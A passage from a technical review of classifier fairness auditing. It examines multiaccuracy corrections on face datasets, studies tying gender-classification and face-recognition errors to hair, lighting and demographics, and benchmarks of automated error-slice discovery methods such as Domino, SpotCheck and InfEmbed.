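The autoencoder gave the lowest error for women in both collections. But among the dark-skinned women in PPB, it gave only one fewer error than the last layer and four fewer than the second-to-last. Its apparent lead in overall error on LFW+a depends on the 4.1% figure. With the 4.9% figure, it ties with the last layer and is behind the second-to-last, which reached 4.5%. The choice of representation therefore made little difference here, so the results are weak evidence that an auditor needs a representation the classifier did not supply.

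The success of the last layer also suggests that the original network failed because the weights it had learned from CelebA did not suit the PPB population, even though it had extracted most of the information it needed from these faces. The network's last layer already computes a weighted sum of the features the auditor used, and a fully fitted last layer leaves no linear pattern in the residual on its own training data. On PPB, however, an auditor that could only add another weighted sum of the same features lowered the error for dark-skinned women from 39.8% to 13.6%.

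### What each round singled out

Kim and colleagues looked at the PPB test images to which the auditor's rules gave the largest and smallest scores. In the first round, the three images with the largest scores all showed women, some black and some white. The images with scores nearest zero all showed men in suits, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the network used suits to identify men. In the second round, after one correction, the images with the largest scores all showed dark-skinned women.

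This sequence fits the error rates, because almost all of the network's mistakes were on women. A rule for women in general captured much of the pattern, and a narrower rule could then capture more. But the sequence is an interpretation of a handful of pictures. Three test images chosen at random would all show women about 9% of the time, so the first round's top images alone are not strong evidence. Kim and colleagues also knew from *Gender Shades* which group to expect. A developer who didn't know of that study might have described the same pictures differently, such as by hairstyle or background.

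### The income and disease experiments

The other two experiments used decision trees as auditors and drew the audit set from the same population as the training data. On the census records, overall error in predicting income fell from 19.3% to 14.7%. Of the four groups defined by race and sex, white men, the majority, had the highest error, which fell from 24.9% to 18.3%. For the disease task, Kim and colleagues used 60 real characteristics of 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, a medical database, but simulated the outcomes with a different polynomial for each combination of age and sex. The error for older women fell from 36.8% to 26.5%, and overall error fell from 18.9% to 16.0%. In both tasks, separate networks trained for each group on the small audit set did worse than the corrected classifier.

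Neither result provides much evidence about how simple errors usually are. In the disease task, the experimenters made older women's outcomes follow a polynomial of degree one, the simplest of the four, so the worst group's pattern was easy to learn. In the income task, an auditor with data on 3,017 people found large errors in a network trained on nine times as many from the same population. Thorough training should have removed such errors, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poor training of their initial models may explain part of the gains.

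### Would a different threshold have done as well?

Women accounted for about 90% of the original network's errors on LFW+a and for 40 of its 41 errors on the PPB test images. Nearly all its mistakes were therefore women classified as men. A developer could reduce such mistakes without looking for any group, by requiring a higher score to classify a face as male. This would fix some errors on women but cause some on men, and Multiaccuracy Boost had the same effect in both collections.

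The simplest possible auditor, which tests only the rule that gives 1 to every image, would have found the problem. Suppose label 1 means "male" and the network's outputs on the PPB test images are all close to 0 or 1. This rule then has a correlation of about 39/415, or 0.094, with the residual, compared with 35/415, or 0.084, for the rule that marks dark-skinned women. By the multiaccuracy test, a general lean towards "male" is a slightly larger violation than the errors on the worst group.

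Kim and colleagues do not report what shifting the threshold alone would have achieved, either in the 2018 version of their paper or in the version published in 2019, including the appendices. A ridge regression usually includes a constant term, so the auditor's corrections may have contained such a shift.

Some evidence suggests that changing the threshold would not have been enough. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, examined the scores of IBM's program on a close reconstruction of PPB. The program classified almost every dark-skinned woman as male or female with near certainty, so a small change of threshold would have corrected few of those errors. But IBM's program may have been more confident than Kim and colleagues' network. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained a small network on CelebA, and it misclassified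 29.5% of the dark-skinned women, so the weakness was not limited to one design.

The pictures from the audit rounds are also evidence against a pure threshold effect. A constant rule would have scored everyone the same, but the auditor's rule gave high scores to women and scores near zero to men in suits. So the auditor learned to tell images apart, though this does not show how much of the improvement came from that.

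### A second gender classifier

Even if a threshold explains little, the auditor may not have found an error group in the usual sense. Among the images that the network classified as male, the errors are exactly the images of women, so predicting the errors there is the same task as recognising women. The auditor could succeed by learning a second, linear gender classifier from the audit images and using it to override the network's decisions.

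Overruling the network in this way is useful and meets the definition of a successful audit. But it shows that gender is easy to predict from the representation, not that the network's errors form a simple group. On LFW+a, the network did no worse on black women than on other women, so its weakness there covered nearly a whole label class. On PPB, skin tone clearly mattered, since the error was 39.8% for dark-skinned women and 5.2% for light-skinned women.

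Two simple comparisons would help separate the explanations. One would choose the best threshold on the audit images and leave the network otherwise unchanged. The other would fit a linear gender classifier to the same representation without using the network. If neither came close to Multiaccuracy Boost, the gain must have come from combining the network with a pattern specific to its errors. These comparisons would be difficult to run on PPB now that the League has stopped distributing it, but the code released by Kim and colleagues uses the LFW+a images.

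### How much the face results support

About half of the original errors on women in LFW+a remained after the correction. Some of these may be unusually difficult photographs, and others may follow a pattern that a weighted sum cannot express. Retraining gave almost the same error rate for women, 11.2%, but caused fewer new errors on men, so Multiaccuracy Boost had not extracted all the useful information from the audit images. The same was true on PPB, where the retrained network correctly classified at least five of the eleven dark-skinned women whom the corrected classifier still got wrong. Since retraining fixed these errors with the same data, the auditor missed them because of its own limits.

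The experiment also examined a case favourable to the auditor, in which the network was tested on a population unlike the one it was trained on. Kim and colleagues could not measure errors by race on CelebA, because it has no race labels. They describe LFW+a as demographically similar to CelebA, but the network's error rate was more than three times as high on LFW+a, so the two collections must differ in other ways. A change of population is one of the conditions under which even a weak auditor should find errors. The face results therefore do not show that the errors remaining on a network's own population are equally simple.

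The size of the error group also helped the auditor. The PPB audit set contained about 183 dark-skinned women, and at the error rate seen in testing, the network would have misclassified about 73 of them. A group making up 1% of the population would have supplied only eight or nine images, too few for a regression to learn much about it. Kim and colleagues reported results only for combinations of sex with race or skin tone, so smaller error groups could have gone unnoticed in both collections.

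Within these limits, the PPB result shows that an auditor can sometimes correct a serious disparity before anyone has named the group it affects. With 855 labelled images and no information about skin tone, a linear auditor removed about two-thirds of the errors on the group that the network classified least accurately. The result does not show that errors are usually this easy to find, and the 2019 version makes a more cautious claim. It omits the LFW+a experiment, moves the income and disease experiments to an appendix, and concludes only that the groups on which a classifier errs "may be efficiently-identifiable".

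## Which visible attributes account for errors on faces

Developers usually describe the people on whom a face classifier errs more often by a visible attribute, such as skin tone or hair. Such an attribute can mark a group of faces on which errors are common without determining which faces in that group the classifier gets wrong. If a few such attributes did account for most errors, an auditor would need only a small test class, and the optimistic conclusion of the 2018 experiment would be easier to accept.

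### High error rates and explanations

Suppose a classifier errs on 100 of 1,000 face images. One group of 200 images contains 60 of the errors, so its error rate is 30%, compared with 5% for the other 800 images. An auditor should report this group, but still has to say what distinguishes its 60 errors from the 140 images the classifier gets right. Because the classifier is right on 70% of the group, someone guessing whether it erred on each image would do best to answer "no" every time, even knowing which images are in the group.

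The share of variation explained puts a number on this. If an error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0, the variance over all the images is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The part that comes from the difference between the group and the rest is

0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.01,

or 11% of the total. The other 89% is variation among images in the group and among images outside it.

Muthukumar and colleagues got similar figures when they tested IBM's gender classifier in 2018. On their 1,204 portraits of parliamentarians, it correctly classified 82.5% of the 212 dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of the people in every other combination of sex and skin tone. These accuracies imply that sex and skin tone together account for about 11% of the variation in errors.

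Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair, so they labelled every woman's hair length. Of the 33 misclassified dark-skinned women, 29 had short hair. But 72% of all the dark-skinned women had short hair, and the program classified 75% of these short-haired women correctly. Adding hair length to sex and skin tone raises the share of variation explained to only about 14%. This figure is approximate because the published results for hair imply somewhat more errors than the overall accuracies do.

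### Skin tone and hair in gender classification

To test whether skin tone itself caused the errors, Muthukumar and colleagues changed only the skin tone in the portraits. Light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so one method shifted the brightness of all skin pixels by the same amount. A slower, more realistic method matched the whole distribution of brightness to that of a different skin type. After lightening, the program correctly classified 5 more of the 212 dark-skinned women with the first method and 9 more with the second. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

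The researchers concluded that skin tone alone has a minimal effect on the program's decisions, which is true of the dark-skinned women as a whole. But the program had misclassified only about 35 of them to begin with, so lightening their skin in the images corrected between a seventh and a quarter of the errors, a modest but not negligible effect.

Researchers tested whether hair explained the errors by training new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude it. The better version correctly classified 82% of dark-skinned women and at least 95% of everyone else, so a classifier can show the same disparity when hair is absent from the images. Hair could still be a cause of the IBM program's errors, because a program may rely on hair when the images include it.

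In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used synthetic faces to vary several attributes separately. An image generator turned each of 1,000 starting points into eight faces, one for every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. The generator sometimes altered other features too, so five people rated each image on every attribute, and their ratings served as the true labels. The researchers then removed children, teenagers, and unrealistic or ambiguous faces, which left 5,335 images.

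Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two networks, both of which had made most of their errors on dark-skinned women in a reconstruction of the parliamentary portraits. On the synthetic faces, changing skin tone made no consistent difference, but both networks had higher error rates on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. In a regression on all the rated attributes, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, and skin tone had a negligible one. The researchers suggest that the portraits had misled earlier researchers because skin tone and hair length were correlated in them. They recommend adding training images of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

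The experiment also had confounders. When the generator lengthened men's hair, it often added a beard, which may have hidden an effect of long hair on men. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. If earrings made the networks more likely to classify a face as female, the networks would have done better on these faces than on the faces of real dark-skinned women, and the experiment would have understated the effect of skin tone. The researchers noticed the earrings only after collecting the ratings, so the regression could not adjust for them.

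Even a simple label such as "short hair" depends on who applies it. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that almost no light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits had short hair, while Muthukumar and colleagues put the share at 46% in a very similar collection.

### Recognising a person

Gender classification labels one face at a time, while face recognition compares two photographs and treats them as showing the same person if their similarity score exceeds a threshold. Similar hairstyles can make two people look alike and cause a false match, in which the system treats them as one person. A new hairstyle can make someone look different and cause a false non-match, in which the system fails to match two photographs of that person. Because these errors depend on pairs of images, the attributes of one face can never fully explain them.

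Face recognition systems have tended to make more false matches and more false non-matches on women. *Facial recognition researchers look for a culprit in gender inequality* (Biometric Update, 2020) described research into whether the cause was facial expression, head pose, hair or hats over the forehead, make-up or imbalanced training data. None of these turned out to be the main cause. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Bhatta, 2023) examined hairstyle in more detail and found that the gap largely disappeared when hairstyles left similar amounts of the face visible in the test images of women and men. This accounts for a difference between two averages, but errors may still be common in both balanced sets, and the result does not identify the photographs that cause them.

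Lighting also matters. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in pairs of photographs and found more false matches when both images were very dark or very bright than when brightness was moderate. Only 62% of the images of white men and 59% of those of white women fell in the recommended range, and images of African Americans were darker on average. Operators can correct part of this by adjusting the lighting when they take the photograph.

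A more recent experiment changed one attribute of a face at a time. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Keep the beard* describes how engineers there used image generators to make 11,821 pairs of faces covering 20 attributes and eight demographic groups. They presented the dataset, CounterFace, in June 2026 and tested six recognition systems on it. Face masks caused significant problems for all six, and sunglasses made almost all of them fail. Amazon's system could recognise people in sunglasses unless they were East Asian.

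Other failures occurred in only one system and with one combination of attributes, such as East Asian men with thick beards or white men with darkened skin. An auditor that tried one attribute at a time would find the problem with masks but could miss these. Some apparent failures may also come from the generator's imperfect edits. In a sample of 1,583 pairs, 84% showed the intended change and 96.9% still showed the same person.

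### What Sony AI's benchmark ties to errors

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) provides the richest set of labels so far. It presents FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people consented to this use and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and many other attributes. The researchers ran widely used models on the images, then used regression and decision trees to find which labels were associated with poor performance. This procedure is in effect an auditor whose test class consists of rules about labelled attributes. The table gives four of the disparities they examined.

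| Task | Group with lower accuracy | Attribute tied to the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying that two photographs show one person | People who use "she/her" | More varied hairstyles |
| Detecting a face (RetinaFace model) | People who use "he/him" | No visible hair, often because of baldness |
| Dividing a face into its parts | Older people | Grey or white facial hair |
| Detecting a person (Faster R-CNN model) | People with lighter skin | Fewer visible points on the body |

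In the last case, another dataset had given the opposite result, with higher accuracy for lighter skin. When Xiang and colleagues kept only images showing most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. A difference would also have been harder to detect with fewer images, but the conflict between the datasets suggests that skin tone was a proxy for pose and obstruction.

Hair also affected gender classification. CLIP, a general model that compares images with text, made the fewest gender errors on people whose hairstyles matched the stereotype for their pronouns. It often misgendered long-haired people who use "he/him".

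The groups with the highest error rates differed between models. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on people with African ancestry and fairly light skin who use "he/him". Another face detector, MTCNN, did best on people with African ancestry and the same skin type who use "she/her", and worst on people with European ancestry and a darker skin type who use "he/him". The attributes that describe one model's errors may therefore not describe another's. The data also limit how finely errors can be broken down, because pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone define 1,234 combinations in the dataset and the median combination has nine images. Xiang and colleagues compared the best and worst groups only among those with at least ten people.

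### Government tests of recognition systems

Government tests measure demographic differences on a larger scale but usually record fewer visible attributes. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that, for many but not all algorithms, groups differed much more in false matches than in false non-matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists summary measures of both kinds of error by age, sex and race, in a table last updated in March 2025. *FRTE Demographics* attributes false non-matches largely to image quality.

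The results of a British test of police software fit this pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec program that police use to search custody photographs for a suspect. Testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police images. At a threshold of 0.80, the program found the right person in at least 98.6% of searches for every combination of ethnicity and sex. The table shows the percentage of searches that returned a false match when the volunteer was not in the database.

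| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 25 times that for Black men, but Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, so neither ethnicity nor sex alone describes the pattern. The six groups together, weighted by the number of volunteers in each, account for only about 5% of the variation in false matches between individual searches at 0.80. The rate for Black women was roughly a hundred times that for white women, but nine in ten searches for Black women returned no false match.

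Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test, but the program then found the right person in only 91.9% of searches. These results come from old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of Idemia's planned replacement reports that the new software can run accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation.

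In live face recognition, a group's false alerts can come from a small share of its members, which a group average does not show. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers who had each walked past police cameras about ten times. Testers compared the video with a watchlist of 180,000 faces that did not include the volunteers. At a threshold of 45, 27 people triggered 48 false alerts. At 55, a setting that police have used, three people triggered seven.

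One of the three was a Black woman. The average false alert rate for the 60 Black women was 0.83%, and the other 59 had no false alerts, so her rate must have been about 50%. She therefore accounted for five of the seven alerts, presumably because her face resembled one on the watchlist. Black women had the highest rate of any group at this threshold, but the label "Black women" poorly describes whom the system mistook for someone else.

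The National Physical Laboratory judged the system equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three people triggered alerts, so the test could hardly have found a significant difference. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were significant, and Black women again had the highest rate.

The share of watchlisted people the system recognised varied slightly more between days and places (84% to 93%) than between ethnic and gender groups (86% to 94%). Only the variation between days and places was statistically significant. The mix of volunteers also changed from day to day, so the two sources of variation are not fully separate.

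### Few attributes or few labels

This evidence may mean that errors on faces follow a few visible attributes. Studies from 2020 and 2025 found that hair played a part in gender classification errors, and studies from 2023 and 2025 found the same for face recognition, across systems of different designs. Masks caused trouble for every system in the CounterFace test. An auditor could find the affected groups with a small class of rules if its representation of faces included hair and face coverings.

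The other reading is that researchers find the attributes they thought to label, because a regression cannot include an attribute that nobody labeled, however many errors it causes. The 2020 search considered hair only where it covered the forehead, and a later comparison found that hairstyle accounted for most of the gap. Balakrishnan and colleagues discovered the earrings by chance. FHIBE records 71 attributes, compared with 7 to 21 in four similar datasets, but even this list is finite. Its images cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more.

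The first reading is well supported for differences between groups, several of which shrank or disappeared once researchers took hair or visibility into account. It has much less support as an explanation of individual errors. Sex, skin tone and hair length explained about 14% of the variation in the IBM program's errors, and ethnicity and sex explained about 5% of the variation in Cognitec's false matches. Longer lists of attributes might explain more, but significant regression coefficients do not show how much more.

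A direct test would be to train one model to predict errors from all the labels in a dataset such as FHIBE and another to predict them from the images, then compare the two on people who were not in the training data. If the second did much better, the errors would follow a pattern that an auditor could find but that nobody had labelled. If both did badly, neither auditor could find most of the remaining errors, either because they had no simple pattern or because there were too few data to reveal it.

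## Automated searches for error groups in image classifiers

Researchers have built auditors that search a representation of the images instead of recorded attributes. They call an error group a "slice" or "blindspot" and usually require it to be coherent, meaning that a person can see what its images have in common. Multiaccuracy has no such requirement. For example, "zebras with people" is a coherent group, but a random selection of misclassified images is not, even though its error rate is 100%.

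### Three choices

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes such an auditor by three choices: how it represents the images, whether and how it reduces that representation to fewer dimensions, and which class of rules it uses to predict which images belong to an error group. An auditor may reduce the dimensions because clusters are generally easier to find in fewer of them. The table compares the 2018 multiaccuracy auditor with five later ones.

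| Auditor | Representation | Reduction | Class of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy auditor | Autoencoder | None | Weighted sums |
| GEORGE | The classifier's own | UMAP, on some datasets | Gaussian regions |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | None | Gaussian regions |
| Barlow | A separate, robust network | None | Decision trees |
| Domino | CLIP | To 128 numbers | Gaussian regions |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own | To 2 numbers | Gaussian regions |

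A Gaussian region is a cloud of points that is densest at its centre and thins out in a bell curve. GEORGE looks for several of these clouds among the images of each class. Spotlight moves a single cloud, subject to a minimum size, through the representation to maximise the average loss of the images under it. Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image. PlaneSpot maps the images to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and looks for clusters.

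Each choice limits what the auditor can find. If the representation has lost the feature that sets a group apart, no rule can recover the group. Dimensionality reduction can push two distinct groups together. A Gaussian region fits a long or branching group badly. When Plumb and colleagues mapped several large image collections in two dimensions, some known error groups stood apart from the other images, but many of these formed small clusters or unusual shapes that a standard clustering method would probably miss.

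### How Domino forms its groups

Some networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors insert as a treatment. They often miss patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed an auditor to find such groups without a label for drains. It works in five steps:

1. CLIP, the model that compares images with text, converts each image in the audit set into a list of numbers. Long lists are cut to 128 numbers by keeping the directions in which the images vary most.
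2. Domino assumes that each image comes from one of 25 clusters. Every cluster has a share of the audit set, a Gaussian region, and its own frequencies of true labels and of predictions.
3. Domino adjusts these quantities until the audit set is as probable as it can make it.
4. It returns the clusters in which the frequencies of true labels and of predictions differ most.
5. It describes each cluster with the phrase that best matches, in CLIP's representation, the difference between the cluster's average image and the average image of its most common class.

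In the third step, Domino maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ,

where zᵢ is the representation of image i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction and j a cluster. The algorithm alternates between two calculations. It works out how probable it is that each image belongs to each cluster, and then it re-estimates every cluster from the images that probably belong to it.

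The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. Suppose clusters A and B are equally common and have the same label frequencies, but the classifier predicts "healthy" for 10% of images in A and 80% in B. An image for which it predicted "healthy" looks 1,000 times more typical of A. With γ = 1, the prediction favours B by a factor of 8, so the image goes to A. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 8^10, or about a billion, and the image goes to B.

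A Domino group depends on the true label and the prediction as well as the image, whereas the rules in the multiaccuracy condition use only the input. If γ is very large, the clusters become the four cells of the confusion matrix (correct positives, correct negatives, false positives and false negatives), and the last two together contain all the mistakes. Only the term for appearance prevents Domino from grouping the images this way.

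As with multiaccuracy, opposite errors can cancel in the fourth step, so Domino would rank a cluster with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives last. It reduces this risk by starting each cluster almost entirely within one cell of the confusion matrix.

### Enumerating combinations of tags

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts from words instead of clusters. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and possible tags for each attribute. It then tags every image. Each group is all the images that share a combination of tags, such as white teddy bears that are not holding anything, so the test class is a set of conjunctions of tags.

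The number of combinations grows quickly. With 72 attributes and four tags for each, there are 3.8 million ways to combine three tags. HiBug2 can skip most of them because adding a tag never enlarges a group. It first discards every tag that fewer than ten images share. It then forms pairs from the remaining tags, discards the small pairs, and builds triples from the rest. This loses no group of ten or more images. For combinations of four tags, Chen and colleagues found this search about 510 times as fast as checking the full list.

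HiBug2 keeps a group in its search even if the group's accuracy looks normal, because accuracy can fall again when another tag is added. It would therefore find the race-and-sex pattern described earlier, but it could not search combinations of tags large enough to reveal the ten-attribute parity.

### Planted groups in Domino's tests

To score an auditor, researchers need to know which groups it should have found, but they cannot list every coherent group in a collection of photographs and check the classifier on each. The error rate of the groups an auditor returns is a poor substitute because, as Plumb and colleagues point out, an auditor could collect just the 10% of "zebras with people" that a classifier gets wrong and so suggest that the classifier fails on all of them. Researchers usually plant an error group by altering the training data, then check whether the auditor recovers it.

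Eyuboglu and colleagues prepared 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one planted group. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. The researchers planted groups by making a subclass rare, making the label correlate with another attribute, or giving part of a subclass wrong labels. They kept a setting only if the classifier's accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the planted group.

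Domino found the planted group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first, out of thousands, was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the group had been planted.

The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of an auditor's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the planted group. An auditor returns several groups, and the score uses only the one that best matches the planted group. A developer who did not know the planted group would have to work out which of the returned groups to trust.

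Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared the search methods using the same CLIP representation for each. On photographs with rare or mislabelled groups, Domino's mixture model reached an average precision of 64%, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. The 2018 multiaccuracy auditor did no better than GEORGE. A weighted sum gives its highest scores to images at the edge of the representation, so it cannot single out a compact cluster surrounded by other images.

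When the planted group came from a correlation, however, sorting the photographs into the four cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino. If a classifier relies heavily on chest drains, most of the collapsed lungs it misses belong to patients without drains, so the list of false negatives is a good approximation to the error group.

Precision also depended on the representation. For trained classifiers and photographs, it was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP than with the classifier's own features. The gap was much smaller for correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on an attribute also represents it. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation for preferring an autoencoder, although the choice made little difference in their own face experiment.

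### SpotCheck

In Domino's settings, a trained classifier could have further error groups that nobody had labelled, and an auditor that found one would get no credit. Plumb and colleagues removed this uncertainty with SpotCheck, a benchmark of computer-drawn images. The classifier has to detect whether an image contains a square. Other features vary at random, such as the square's colour, the background texture, and the presence of circles or text.

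The benchmark has 100 configurations with one to three planted groups each. Five to seven features define each group, for example "a small orange square and blue text on a grey background". The researchers mislabeled every training image in a planted group. The resulting classifiers were right on about 99% of the other images and wrong on nearly all images in the planted groups.

Each auditor could return ten groups. A returned group matches a planted group if at least 80% of the returned group's images belong to the planted group. The auditor has found a planted group if the returned groups that match it together contain at least 80% of its images. Suppose a planted group has 100 images. One returned group of 50 images contains 45 of them, and another of 40 contains 38 others. Both match, and together they contain 83 of the 100 images, so the auditor has found the planted group.

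The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no planted group. The table gives both rates, along with the discovery rate in a later test on photographs.

| Auditor | Planted groups found, SpotCheck | False discoveries, SpotCheck | Planted groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

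All four auditors found a smaller share of the planted groups when a classifier had more of them. A large part of their failures came from merging two or three groups into one. Every auditor except Spotlight also did worse on groups defined by more features, which were also rarer. All four had trouble with groups that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

In the tuning runs, an auditor's bound strongly affected the result. Barlow found 7% of the planted groups when its decision tree was limited to three levels and 48% when the limit was eleven. PlaneSpot found 85% with a two-dimensional map but only 53% with a 16-dimensional one. Two settings of Spotlight's minimum size had the same average discovery rate but differed clearly in how specific the groups they found were. A developer cannot tune these settings this way on a real classifier, because that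 requires knowing the error groups in advance.

Plumb and colleagues ran the test on photographs with 100,000 images from MS-COCO, a collection with labelled objects. They planted error groups such as "zebras" and "elephants with people" in classifiers that detect animals. All four auditors had lower discovery rates than on SpotCheck, even though the researchers reduced both thresholds from 80% to 50%. The search was again harder when the groups were more numerous or more specific. The researchers could not count false discoveries, because a returned group that matched no planted group might have been a genuine error group.

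### Newer auditors

The auditors in these early tests have since been overtaken. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, dropped the assumption that an error group forms a Gaussian cloud. Their auditor links each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation. It then gives every image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

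where lᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share of the audit set. The first term favours images with high losses, and the second favours images that are neighbours of one another, so the group can follow a curved or irregular shape. In principle, the auditor can select any set of images up to the size limit. The neighbour term does the work that a limited class of rules does in other auditors.

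On 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark, this auditor had the highest precision-at-10 for all three kinds of planted group.

| Auditor | Correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot, the best of the four auditors on SpotCheck, came last here. An auditor's success evidently depends on how well its assumptions fit the groups the experimenters planted, and its user does not know what the real groups look like.

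In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) gave Domino's mixture model more information about each case. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR-JPG collection, planted three kinds of error group, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The auditor received the image, the radiologist's report, technical data about the recording, or a combination of these. The last row of the table gives the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute, the share an auditor would get without any search.

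| Information used | Correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and technical data | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Technical data | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Report and technical data | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| No search | 47% | 30% | 67% |

The rare subclass consisted of X-rays taken from the side, and the technical data record the direction of the view, which explains the 91%. For wrong labels, the search on images alone did no better than a list of all the mistakes. The planted group made up only 60 of the 300 test images (20%). All versions improved significantly when Liu and colleagues raised this share to 30%, so a shortage of examples explains at least part of the failure.

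*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) audits concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict concepts people can name, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then derive the label from them. The auditor changes each predicted concept in misclassified images to see which ones most influence the label, then clusters the images by their scores on those concepts. To explain a cluster, the auditor lists the concepts whose change would most affect which images belong to that cluster.

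The table compares precision-at-10 on concept bottleneck models for four datasets. The error groups include landbirds photographed over water (Waterbirds), men with blond hair (CelebA) and cats outdoors (MetaShift). In MNIST-Sum, the classifier adds two handwritten digits, and the researchers made certain pairs rare or gave them a misleading colour.

| Dataset | Spotlight | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
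|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 22% | 20% | 72% | 78% |
| CelebA | 0% | 49% | 55% | 63% | 92% |
| MetaShift | 20% | 83% | 60% | 70% | 82% |
| MNIST-Sum | 5% | 17% | 50% | 44% | 95% |

CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because its concepts include the attributes that define the known groups, such as a water background or the colour red. Its scores show how well an auditor can do when somebody has already thought of the right attribute. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may perform worse when the list of concepts is incomplete.

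The size of a group in the audit set also affects these scores. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 100% for Domino on Waterbirds, compared with 72% in the table. The official Waterbirds validation set lacks the correlation between bird and background that misleads the classifier, so it contains many landbirds over water. Konforti and colleagues replaced it with a sample of the training images, which has few such pictures. This replacement probably explains part of the difference, although the two teams also audited different classifiers.

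### Errors that nobody planted

The same auditors can search for errors that arose in ordinary training. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) examined a ResNet-18, a small image network, on 5,000 test images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The network classified 69% of the images correctly. For each test image, the researchers estimated how leaving out each training image would have changed the network's loss. Their auditor, InfEmbed, groups test images with similar patterns of influence, assuming that the network's errors within a group have the same cause.

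The search found 25 groups, each with at least 25 images and accuracy no higher than 40%. Together they contained 954 images, or 19% of the total, and the network classified 34.9% of these correctly. The groups accounted for about 620 of the network's roughly 1,550 errors, or 40%.

Some groups have an obvious description. Most images in one group showed sidewinders, which the network often mistook for horned vipers, another kind of snake. Another group combined vine snakes with analogue clocks, which nobody would have thought to put together. The training images that most harmed the network's performance on this group all showed a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake.

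The figure of 40% probably overstates how much of the error an auditor could predict. If only the network's last layer is considered, Wang and colleagues show that InfEmbed measures the similarity of two images by

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′],

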